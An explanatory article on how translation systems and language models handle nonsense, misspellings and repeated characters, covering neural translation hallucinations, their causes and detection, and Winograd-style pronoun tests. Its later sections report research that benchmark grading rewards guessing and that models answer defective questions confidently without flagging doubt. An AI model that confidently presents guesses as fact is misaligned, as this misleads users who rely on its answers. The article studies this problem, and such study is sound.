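A service that treats every strange word as a mistake will mangle Hofstadter's paragraph but do well on ordinary messages, where strange words mostly are mistakes. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) measured how much such mistakes hurt the systems of that time. They collected real spelling and grammar errors from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays and put them into transcripts of TED talks, replacing up to half of the words. Google Translate's BLEU score for translation into English fell from 43.3 to 16.7 for French, from 38.7 to 18.6 for German, and from 26.5 to 12.3 for Czech.

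Running Google's spell-checker before translation raised the French score to 21.4 and the German score to 25.0, but these gains recovered only a fraction of the loss. It lowered the Czech score to 11.2, because Czech words have so many forms that the checker's first suggestion was often wrong.

The researchers also tried a German version of the well-known claim that people can read words with scrambled letters. A German speaker who had never seen the text translated it easily. Google Translate apparently turned "Buhcstbaen" (scrambled from "Buchstaben", meaning "letters") into "boulders" and left "Wrot" (from "Wort", meaning "word") unchanged. One research system copied most of the scrambled words, while another wrote fluently about crude oil and recycling. Hofstadter's test showed the same kinds of behavior: guessing from resemblance, copying, and writing plausible English with little basis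 in the source.

Systems can learn to handle misspellings better. Belinkov and Bisk took a network that reads words letter by letter and trained it on French sentences with added errors, paired with the correct English translations. The table gives the network's BLEU scores.

| Training text | Clean test text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Real human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
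| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| A mixture of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error helped with that kind and hardly at all with the others. The score of 36.0 for human errors is probably too high, because the training and test errors came from the same lists and the network could have memorized particular misspellings. Training on the mixture worked fairly well on every kind of error but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points.

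When a misspelled French word is paired with a correct English translation, the model lowers its loss by treating the misspelling as the word the writer meant, so training on such pairs encourages repair. The loss is lowest when the model matches what translators usually did, so a model would learn to translate a deliberately invented word with another invented word only if such pairs were common in the training data. Web text contains many typos, so commercial systems probably get some training in repair even if nobody adds errors on purpose.

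Invented words are also hard to filter out before they reach the translator. The linguist Mark Liberman pointed out on Language Log that "Jabberwocky" would pass the most obvious test for gibberish, which is whether its letter sequences are probable in the language. A test based on whole words might catch the poem, depending on the word list and the threshold, but it would presumably also catch many names and misspellings, which users want the system to handle.

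### Recovering the words behind the nonsense

The translation services apparently worked from spelling and, at most, nearby context. A large language model can use a whole passage and, with the right prompt, can recover meaning from text full of invented words. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of English texts with random nonsense and asked models to turn the result back into normal English.

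A program separated each content word from its suffix, swapped the stem for a nonsense word, and put the suffix back. "A boy walked into a store" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". The program kept articles, pronouns, prepositions, most auxiliary verbs, numerals, capitals and punctuation. Within a passage, the same nonsense word always replaced the same original. Unlike Hofstadter's inventions, these words were unrelated to the originals, and the researchers chose ones with few English lookalikes, so guessing from spelling would not work.

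In the main test, GPT-5.1 translated 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. To score each translation, Lupyan and Yang had another model turn it and the original into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 when they paired each translation with a different original from the same genre. GPT-5.1 was therefore recovering something specific to each passage, not just writing a typical podcast or screenplay.

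It is harder to say how much meaning the model recovered. The researchers acknowledge that a translation with a middling score can have the right gist and wrong details, or some right details and the wrong gist. One original sentence describes an old mare grazing in the sunniest spot on a hillside and nibbling the grass. When the model saw only the nonsense version of that sentence, it wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, which scored 0.37. When it saw a longer stretch of the passage, it scored 0.64, but the mare was now a young person playing, and there was still no grass. The new translation was closer mainly in its general scene, where somebody moves about outdoors in search of something better. A translation that scores near the average of 0.59 can evidently leave out most of what a reader would want to know.

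The best result, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. To test whether the model needed to have seen a text before, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source such as Wikipedia and the other from an unpublished student essay. The familiar texts averaged 0.69 and the new ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a real effect, and the gap of 0.08 is half the model's advantage over the baseline in the main test. But some new texts scored very high, including a student essay passage at 0.92, against 0.54 for Wikipedia on the same subject, so the model can't have depended on recalling the text.

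### How the clues combine

Worked examples in a companion paper, *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), show where the information comes from. One passage about American law includes "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint, the strith phlaint is whoaped". The function words "if" and "with" set up a condition and a relation between two things. The ending of "whoaped" marks something that happens to one of them. The repetition of "phlaint" suggests that they are the same kind of thing, and "strith" and "sprarb" tell them apart. Capital letters in "the Staught Splunk" suggest a place name. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that the place was the United States and that a state law conflicted with federal law.

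Numbers can be even stronger clues to meaning. A sports report published on the day of the test contained "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards, again correctly, because numbers of that size in that pattern are typical of American football.

Each clue may be weak alone, but they multiply. Suppose that one passage in 500 is about football, that the pattern with 88 and 884 is 200 times as common there as elsewhere, and that the phrase about paying someone "$12 proose" is 25 times as common. If the clues are independent, the odds that the passage is about football are roughly

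(1 / 500) × 200 × 25 = 10

or 10 to 1. Either clue alone would leave the odds below even. Once the topic is clear, it narrows the choice for every other word, including those in sentences that have no numerals. These figures are invented, and a model needn't do the calculation in this form. Lupyan and Yang say that they don't know whether models identify the topic first or build up to it from smaller patterns.

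Their experiments do show that the clues matter. Recovery was better in passages with a higher share of function words, and significantly worse when they also replaced the auxiliary verbs, or the auxiliaries and prepositions, with nonsense. Removing most punctuation also made it worse, as did removing the numerals and capitals. Common verbs such as "think", "know" and "want" were the easiest words to recover, and nouns were among the hardest. This makes sense, since far fewer words fit in "I ___ that" than in "the ___".

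Words that occurred several times in a passage were easier to recover. Yet when the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", which hides all repetition, the average score stayed the same. Some passages became impossible to recover, while others came out much better than before. One possible explanation is that nonsense words also mislead the model in a way that "BLANK" doesn't. The model splits them into pieces that belong to real words, and these suggest false meanings, as Hofstadter's words did. The prompt told the model to ignore any resemblance to English, but it may not be able to do so entirely.

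### Right in outline, wrong in detail

The details of these translations are often wrong. In the football report, the Steelers became the Giants and the Dolphins became the Eagles. The writer had warned readers not to forget a player's seven years of "relative mediocrity", which Gemini turned into seasons of "steady growth". Both phrases fit the grammar, but their meanings are nearly opposite. In the legal passage, a rule about medical device labels became one about cigarettes.

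When every content word was blanked, Gemini 3 Pro again wrote about cigarettes, but this time it correctly named Massachusetts as the state whose law the courts had blocked. The US Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules on cigarette advertising in 2001 because they conflicted with federal law, and the model may have named the state because of that case rather than the one in the original text.

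One real word can change the whole reading. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took a new Reddit post in which someone asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense version into a question about the flavoring MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers put back the single word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef, which is very close to the original. Both answers were detailed and read equally well, and the first contained no sign that its subject was wrong.

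The prompt partly explains this confidence. Lupyan and Yang told the model that nonsense had replaced real words and that it should be specific instead of writing "something" or "someone". The task was therefore to reconstruct a hidden original, which could then be compared with the answer. Neither "Jabberwocky" nor Hofstadter's paragraph has such an original. Turning the "slithy toves" into, say, "hungry wolves" would follow this prompt but would be a bad translation of Carroll.

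Carroll's own poem is also useless as a test, because models recognize it. They still identified it after Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of its content words, including the invented ones, with different nonsense. They could identify it even from a first stanza with "BLANK" in place of every content word.

People can also do some of this. In earlier work that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a children's story of about 600 words in which nonsense words replaced the content words. Of those who read it, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket", while nobody who hadn't read the story did. The models seem far better at the task, but nobody has yet measured how well people can do with time and practice.

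### Which models can do it

Lupyan and Yang's comparison between models bears most directly on training, but they give it only in a footnote, without figures. Base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of general text, could not do the task at all. Models with further training to follow instructions did it badly. The only models that succeeded were reasoning models, which have additional training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1.

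Next-token training may still teach something useful here. A base model could fail simply because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request. Size could also explain part of the difference, since the successful models were among the largest available, while the base model on the researchers' list had 27 billion parameters. The knowledge that 88 and 884 suggest football presumably comes from predicting ordinary text, and later training seems to add a way of using it. A reasoning model can propose that "phlaint" means "law", check this against the other sentences and revise it, whereas a model that answers at once has to settle on a reading in its first few words. A dedicated translation system also answers at once, and it usually can't be told that the words are nonsense.

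Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison in their preprint *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). They described the rules of made-up languages to models in plain English, without examples, and asked for text in those languages. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 (with its reasoning mode on and off), giving each model 50 attempts at every task.

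The hardest task was translating into a language with about 17 rules, written mostly in digits and punctuation. The correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying could not help. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and measured the overlap in short character sequences between an answer and the correct one. With reasoning on, Qwen3 had a median score of 0.65. The next-best result was GPT-4o's 0.06, so Qwen3 without reasoning scored no higher than that. OLMo and the base model had medians of 0. Qwen3's weights were the same with and without reasoning, so nearly all of its improvement came from writing out the steps.

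An easier translation task used a language written in letters, with verb endings that changed meaning between two systems. For example, "-qw" marked the past tense in one and the future in the other. All the models, including the base model, came closer to the right answer than random strings did. This is weak evidence that they applied the rules, because the correct endings appear in the prompt and a model could score above random strings by repeating them in the wrong places. Qwen3 occasionally produced exact matches with reasoning on, which is much better evidence that it had applied the rules.

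Another task directly addresses the worry about copying. Zimmerman and colleagues listed letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for a story in a language made of them. In GPT-4o's stories, a median of 57% of the letter pairs came from the list. When GPT-4o was given the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English, the median was 0.2%. The base model's results did not differ reliably between the two conditions. In a third group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every clause, and all of them chose less closely related verbs when told emphatically that the two verbs must be unrelated.

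The models were old by the time the study appeared, so newer ones would probably do better. Difficulty depended on more than the number of rules. Writing a story in rare letter pairs involves essentially one rule, yet most models did worse on it than on the tasks with extra verbs, which have two or three. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of failure was whether the answer had to avoid normal English altogether. The researchers suggest that next-token training ties a model's grammatical ability too closely to the familiar words in its training data. Tokenizers also split unfamiliar strings into many small tokens, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

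Coining words for "Jabberwocky" in another language would require the same departure from familiar vocabulary, plus an ear for what sounds funny. A user can at least tell an LLM to invent words, which Hofstadter could not do with the translation services of 2022. But Lupyan's experiments stay within English and ask for real words, and Zimmerman's group supplied the rules for the invented ones, so neither measures how well a model would coin its own words for a translation.

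## Repeated characters and random strings

Repeated characters give translation services almost no clues to work with, unlike Hofstadter's invented words, which had Swedish endings and stood among real Swedish words. In April 2017, when Google's NMT system was still new, Mark Liberman typed two Thai characters that form no word, ไๅ, into Google Translate and repeated the pair up to about 50 times. Language Log's *A long short-term memory of Gertrude Stein* lists the English output for each length, and the table shows a selection.

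| Repeats of ไๅ | English output |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | What |
| 3–5 | Are you |
| 7–9 | This is it. |
| 10–17 | This is how it is |
| 18–24 | This is how it is supposed to be. |
| 25 | This is how it is made to be. |
| 27 | This is how you will have this is that it is. |

Readers tried other scripts and posted the results in the comments. Strings of the Japanese character り ("ri") gave "Lithium Illuminator", "It is a rice cake" or "I was disappointed that it was awesome", depending on their length. The Russian "ко" repeated 124 times gave "In my opinion, there are no translations available", which was presumably another accident rather than a refusal to translate. A long row of the Chinese character 可 gave "This item is eligible for Free International Shipping", which almost certainly came from online shops in the training data.

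Repeating a common English word had a milder effect. A reader of *Electric sheep*, the Language Log post in which Liberman explains these results, asked for a Spanish translation of repeated "he". Ten repeats produced seven copies of "él", the correct word, but 26 produced "El hee el heeeeeeeeeeeee heehe".

The best-known cases date from July 2018. Fortune (2018) traced them to a Reddit forum, where users had repeatedly typed "dog" and translated it from languages such as Hawaiian. The technology site Motherboard reported that "dog" typed 19 times and translated from Maori became a warning that the "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and that the world was approaching "the end times and Jesus' return". Translations of "ag" strings from Somali mentioned cubits and the "sons of Gershon". Some users suspected that the text came from private messages. Google's spokesperson, Justin Burr,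 denied this and called the output "a function of inputting nonsense into the system". After Motherboard sent Google an example, that translation disappeared.

### How repetition turns into a sentence

Burr's answer is true, but it doesn't explain why nonsense comes out as fluent English. Alexander Rush, a specialist in computer translation at Harvard, told Motherboard that a neural translation system is "trained to produce something, at all costs, that also looks like human language".

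If a user types "dog" 19 times into an encoder-decoder that translates from Maori, the system splits the string into familiar tokens, and the encoder computes a vector for each one, as it would for a sentence. But inputs unlike the text in the corpus add nothing to the training loss, so the encoder has not learned what vectors to produce for 19 repetitions of "dog", and the decoder has not learned what to do with them.

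In an ordinary sentence, the decoder's attention moves from one source word to another as it translates. When the source is "dog" repeated 19 times, the source vectors differ mainly in their information about position. If they were identical, each "dog" would get the same weight, 1/19, and the weighted average would equal the vector of a single "dog". This average would be the same at every step, so the decoder couldn't use the source to determine which word to write next or how much was left to translate.

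The output therefore depends mostly on the target-side prior. The encoding still makes the decoder favour some first word, perhaps for no good reason. The decoder then chooses each later word using the words it has already produced, so at each step it has more English to continue. After "This is how it is", the words "supposed to be" are a likely continuation in English, whatever the Thai characters were.

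The input's length still matters a little, because each added pair of characters shifts the vectors. The output changes only when the shift is large enough for a different token to score highest. This would explain why 18 to 24 repeats gave the same sentence and 25 gave a new one.

Liberman attributed the erratic results to the recurrent design of Google's network, which feeds its own earlier states back into each new calculation. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum compared the results to those of a simple rule for rewriting strings of letters, which behaves very differently for 13, 14 and 17 copies of "b". Recurrence may well have made the problem worse, but Transformers, which have no recurrence of this kind, also produce text unrelated to the source. They still feed each output token back into the decoder, so that feedback is probably a more important cause than recurrence.

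According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), "hallucination" originally referred to translations like these, unrelated to their source, and later to false statements by language models in general.

### Measuring the influence of the source

Voita's group tested part of this account in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method for following training divides the credit for each prediction between the source and the translation so far. The first word depends entirely on the source, because nothing precedes it, and the source's share then falls as the translation grows. This happens in good translations too, where the decoder increasingly has to keep the sentence grammatical. When the researchers made the model continue the beginning of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped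 sharply at all later positions. This happened even when the beginning was only one token long, so a single bad first word can be enough to produce a translation unrelated to its source.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applied a similar measure, ALTI+, to hallucinated translations and confirmed that the model made little use of the source when producing them. Both experiments used real source sentences, so they support the later steps of the explanation better than the part about identical copies of "dog".

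The problem comes partly from exposure bias, which arises because the model learns to predict each next word from a human translation but in use has to predict it from its own output. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested the effect of this bias with a German–English system trained only on medical text. Human judges found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of its translations of other medical text, but in 33% to 35% of its translations of law, software text, subtitles and the Koran.

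The researchers compared the probabilities the system gave to correct translations of this unfamiliar text with those it gave to random medical sentences. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable.

This helps explain why a wider search can produce more hallucinations. Suppose the first word of the correct translation has a probability of 0.3 and the first word of a stock phrase 0.02, so the correct translation leads by 15 to 1. Suppose each later word has a probability of 0.2 in the correct translation and 0.3 in the stock phrase. The stock phrase then gains a factor of 1.5 with each word, so after seven more words it has gained a factor of 17 and is ahead. A narrow beam search would have dropped it after the first word, but a wide one may keep it until it becomes the more probable option. In one of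 Wang and Sennrich's systems, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with a single candidate to 33% with four and 39% with 50.

Minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own translations, reduced the hallucination rate with four candidates only from 33% to 26%, so it doesn't solve the problem. In experiments by Voita's group, it also made models rely more on the source.

### Why the output was religious

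Sean Colbath, a machine translation scientist at BBN Technologies, told Motherboard that the oddest output came from Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which have relatively little translated text. Because the Bible exists in many languages, Google may have used it to train the system for these three. Given meaningless input, the system would then produce biblical English.

This is a conjecture, and Google declined to say whether its training data included religious texts. The Somali output fits it well, because the Book of Numbers mentions the sons of Gershon and Exodus describes a courtyard of a hundred cubits. The Maori output fits less well, because the Doomsday Clock dates from 1947. If that text came from the training data, a modern religious publication is a more likely source than the Bible.

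Wang and Sennrich's medical system shows the same effect in reverse. It translated a German line of the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to the deniers"), as "Do not drive or use machines". It kept the negative command and filled in the rest from package leaflets.

Experimental evidence also suggests that bad pairs in the training data determine what kind of hallucination a system produces. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on 160,000 good sentence pairs. They added 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12% of the total, to the training data for each of four of these systems, with a different pattern of repetition for each. They then checked the translations of 21 test sentences by hand.

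| Wrong pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU on an ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | no hallucinations | 33.65 |
| All sources and targets different | 7 fluent but unrelated translations | 33.75 |
| 21 targets, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence | 33.26 |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different targets | 16 repetitive, unrelated translations | 34.03 |
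| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | all 21 wrong translations, reproduced exactly | 33.89 |

The pattern with repeated targets is the most relevant to Colbath's conjecture. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation, the system trained on this pattern wrote "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". It had never seen the German sentence, but that sentence came from the same corpus as all the source sentences that had been paired with wrong translations. For text of that kind, the system had learned that any of 21 fixed sentences was a fairly likely translation. If each had a probability of about 1 in 21, it would be much more probable than any single correct wording, as copied source sentences were in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment.

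By contrast, when one source sentence has 1,000 different targets, the best prediction is the prior over targets, much as in a fully shuffled corpus. The system trained this way translated the same German sentence as a rambling passage about what "the us, for example" had been in the past. The test sentences for this system and the one trained on repeated pairs had appeared in training with wrong translations, so these two results apply to memorized inputs, not new ones.

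The exact counts are unreliable because there were only 21 test sentences, and they were lower from English to German (3, 2 and 10 hallucinations for the first three kinds of noise). The noise hardly changed the BLEU scores, so a developer who looked only at ordinary test scores wouldn't notice the problem. The errors can also spread when one system produces training data for another. When the system with repeated targets back-translated a million English sentences, an automatic check flagged 7,280 likely hallucinations. It flagged only three for the system with repeated sources, though the check was poor at catching repetitive output.

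*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) tests larger systems, the M2M-100 family of encoder-decoders for 100 languages, on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the average share of translations to and from English that were hallucinations, grouped by the amount of training data for the other language.

| Model | Parameters | Little data | Medium | Much data |
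|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

A few languages account for much of the first column, since the median rates there were all below 3%. Even so, the gap between languages with little data and those with much is very large, which agrees with the finding by Voita's group that models trained on more data rely more on the source. The smallest model, SMaLL100, did far better than expected for its size. It was trained on equal amounts of data for every language pair, and its decoder has three layers instead of twelve. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that the weaker decoder makes the model depend more on the encoder.

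They also found that more than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. Different models produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated inputs, and the researchers found exact matches in the web data used for training. So hallucinations in languages with little data can be pieces of the training text. It remains unknown whether this happened in Google's Maori system in 2018.

### One extra word

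Even a small change to an ordinary sentence can cause a hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) took sentences that a system translated reasonably well and inserted a single token. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no words in common with the old one. According to a set of study notes, *Hallucination*, they could cause hallucinations in 73% of German test sentences when the system took the most probable token at each step, and in 48% with beam search. A small Transformer hallucinated on 15%.

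The researchers chose from hundreds of tokens and several positions, so the 73% seems to be the share of sentences that at least one insertion could break. The risk from any single insertion would be much lower. Beam search helped here, while a wider beam did harm in Wang and Sennrich's experiment. The difference may be that the source here was still almost intact, so a better search could find a good translation. Training on sentences with inserted tokens also helped, but mostly against the token types and positions used in training, much as training on one kind of misspelling gave little protection against others.

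Raunak and colleagues asked which sentences are so fragile. They trained ten models on random subsets of their corpus and measured how much better a model translated each sentence when that sentence had been in its training data. A large difference means the models had memorized the sentence's translation instead of learning to translate it from other examples. They then took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random ones, and put each of 30 common words at the beginning of each sentence.

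Of the memorized sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, for a total of 431 hallucinations, while only one random sentence produced any, and it produced just one. The contrast shrank to 42 sentences against 2 when the researchers measured memorization with BLEU instead of a character-based score, and to 8 against 4 when they counted only exact matches. The models also spread their attention less widely on memorized sentences and gave more of it to the last token (35%, compared with 25%).

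One of the most memorized sentences was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". This shows that repeated words do occur in parallel corpora, but the models apparently memorized this example instead of learning the general rule of translating the word once and repeating it as often as the source does. A system without that rule would not be expected to output "dog" 19 times.

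Unfamiliar symbols can have the same effect as extra words. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes inserting the "unknown" token into 200 Romanian sentences that a system had translated well. Translation quality fell steeply, especially when the token came early. Inserting the common Romanian word "e" did less damage. The same treatment harmed an Estonian system much less, so the effect depends on the system.

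### Detecting hallucinations

A translation service could hide the doomsday texts if it could recognize them. The easiest signal to compute is the probability that the system gave its own output, usually expressed as an average log-probability per token, but it is not very reliable. In the invented example above, the average after eight words is −1.56 nats for the correct translation and −1.54 for the stock phrase, so any threshold that rejected the stock phrase would also reject the correct translation. A memorized training sentence could score even higher.

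The decoder computes a probability for every token, so Liberman was, strictly speaking, wrong to argue in a comment that probability doesn't really apply to these networks. But he was right that the probabilities mean little for inputs like these, because training never corrected them on such inputs.

A second signal is how much the source influences the translation, which ALTI+ measures. Guerreiro's group flagged translations whose ALTI+ scores were as low as the lowest 0.02% on test sets where the models worked well. To avoid false alarms, they dropped cases where the similarity in meaning between source and translation was among the top 10% of scores on those test sets. They measured this similarity with LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in many languages into comparable vectors. They couldn't apply ALTI+ to ChatGPT because the method requires access to the network's internal calculations.

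Similarity of meaning can also serve by itself as a signal of hallucination, using only the source and its translation. Raunak's automatic check looked for hallucinations among the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources. One noisy system produced 154 translations with suspicious repetition, but none was in the lowest 1%, so the cutoff missed them all.

Guerreiro's group flagged a translation as repetitive if its most frequent four-word run occurred at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source. Earlier work had found no false alarms with this test, but it doesn't suit repeated input. Nineteen "dog"s contain the run "dog dog dog dog" 16 times, so a translation would have to repeat a four-word run 18 times to be flagged. The test also wouldn't flag the doomsday text, which isn't repetitive. A LaBSE check would probably catch it, because its similarity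 to the source should be very low.

### Why the system answers anyway

The training data for a 2017 encoder-decoder contained hardly any examples of a translator declining to translate, so the model had no way to learn when to decline. Liberman suggested adding "a front end trained to recognize sufficiently unlikely stuff" outside the network. This filter would estimate how probable the source text is, which the translation loss does not measure.

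Some of the famous inputs would have been easy to catch. Maori spelling doesn't use the letter "d", so a simple check of letters would have stopped "dog". But a filter can also block legitimate text. If 100 requests in a million are gibberish, a filter that catches 99 of them but also stops one in 1,000 ordinary requests would block about 1,000 ordinary requests, or ten for every piece of gibberish. Many of these would be names, product codes or song lyrics. Showing a warning beside the translation would do less harm than refusing to translate.

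Google doesn't seem to have added a filter in the first year or so. In Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018), Liberman noted that old examples no longer worked, but thought this was because further training had changed the hallucinations. A reader had just typed repeats of "Ka pi li ar ai" and received a series of sentences about a liar under arrest, apparently because "li ar" looks like "liar". With more repeats, the system stopped producing English and returned something close to the input.

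LLMs have seen plenty of text in which people admit they don't know or understand something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for why these models still guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never scores worse on average, even for a stranger's birthday, where *p* may be 1/365. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

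Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain.

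*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about grading and identifies a second incentive. Many models learn from human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The same preference should apply to translation, especially when the rater can't read the source.

The argument about grading applies less well to translation, because it concerns questions with a right answer that the model might guess by luck, and 20 "ba"s have no right translation. Scores such as BLEU do favor an attempt over a refusal, as do most of the rewards used in training. But the main difficulty is that ordinary translation tests contain hardly any inputs that a model should refuse. A penalty for wrong answers would make a model more cautious about hard sentences without teaching it that some strings aren't sentences. The grading of LLM benchmarks also can't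 explain what Google Translate did in 2017, when a lack of examples was enough to cause the behavior.

### Refusals by large language models

Guerreiro's group also had the March 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) translate English sentences with small changes, such as misspellings, into 31 other languages. On average, it hallucinated on 0.059% of sentences for languages with little data, 0.183% for those with a medium amount and none for those with the most. The corresponding rates for the largest M2M model were 0.296%, 0.017% and zero.

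ChatGPT failed in different ways, including translating into the wrong language, adding extra text and making remarks instead of translating. It wrongly refused to translate one English sentence, writing that "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". The test counted any output with almost no overlap with the reference translation as a hallucination, so it did not distinguish refusals from invented sentences. A test with non-language strings would have to distinguish them, because refusing to translate those strings would be correct. Most of ChatGPT's failures disappeared when the researchers asked again, so whether a user saw a translation or a refusal depended partly on chance.

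Those rates were measured on a very old model, using sentences that made sense. More recent evidence on whether LLMs point out defective input comes from question answering. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that left out necessary information, such as who or what the question was about. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered instead, they mentioned the gap or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 cases (5.7%), and 52% of the answers were wrong. Across all questions, 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Users can't count on a model's wording to warn them that a fluent translation came from a meaningless string either.

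## Sentences that cannot be translated without knowing what they mean

Translating nonsense is a weak test of whether a system understands meaning. To translate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" into French correctly, a system needs only the usual French for each word and the right endings, and networks mostly get endings right even in nonsensical sentences. A system could write the same French whether it understood every word or none. Invented words are no better, because they have no agreed translation unless they are based on a real text, as were the nonsense passages whose meaning LLMs recovered.

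An ordinary sentence can be a better test if the target language requires a choice that the source leaves open. In French, a "pen" is a "stylo" if it is for writing and a "parc" if it is for a small child to play in, and "it" can be "il" or "elle". Each option is a regular translation of the English word and fits the grammar, so a translator has to choose by what the sentence means.

### Bar-Hillel's box

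The best-known sentence of this kind is "The box was in the pen". In Bar-Hillel's (1960) *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early researcher in machine translation, claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

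Readers can do it because they know, although the story never mentions size, that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that enough words on either side would determine the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who add knowledge of their own. He also gave two sentences that contain the same words, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that only checks which words occur nearby has to translate "pen" the same way in both, even though its meaning differs.

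Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He called the idea of a machine with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and in 1960 he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

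He was right that translation sometimes requires knowledge that the text doesn't contain, but his view that machines couldn't have such knowledge now looks wrong. He was thinking of knowledge that people would have to put into the machine, whereas LLMs learn much of it by predicting text. He also claimed less about the practical consequences than his title suggests. He didn't know how often such sentences occur and accepted that a whole article might contain none, which fits the earlier estimate that resolving rare ambiguities reduces the training loss very little. He concluded that, in practice, high-quality translation would still need a human editor.

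A correct translation of Bar-Hillel's sentence proves little today, because the sentence is famous and an LLM has probably seen it with an explanation. A program that always translated "pen" as "playpen" would also get it right, though he pointed out that such an arbitrary rule would fail on the next example.

### One "it", two French pronouns

Modern tests pair a sentence with a near-copy in which the pronoun refers to something else. *Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) starts from the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", and a second version ends in "small". Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In French, the first version ends "parce qu'il est trop grand", since "trophée" is masculine, and the second ends "parce qu'elle est trop petite", since "valise" is feminine. The pair wouldn't work in German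 with the usual words, "Pokal" and "Koffer", because both are masculine and "it" becomes "er" either way.

The decoder has to write "il" or "elle" before it reaches the adjective. The deciding word, "large" or "small", also comes after "it" in the English, but the encoder reads in both directions, so the vector for "it" can already contain this information when the decoder chooses the pronoun. The model may not have learned to use the information, because it could also choose a pronoun from several simpler cues.

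| Cue | "too large" (should be "il") | "too small" (should be "elle") |
|---|---|---|
| "Il" is more frequent in French | right | wrong |
| "It" refers to the subject of the main clause | right | wrong |
| "It" refers to the nearest noun before it | wrong | right |
| People more often call suitcases "too small" than trophies | right | right |
| The model saw this sentence in training | right | right |

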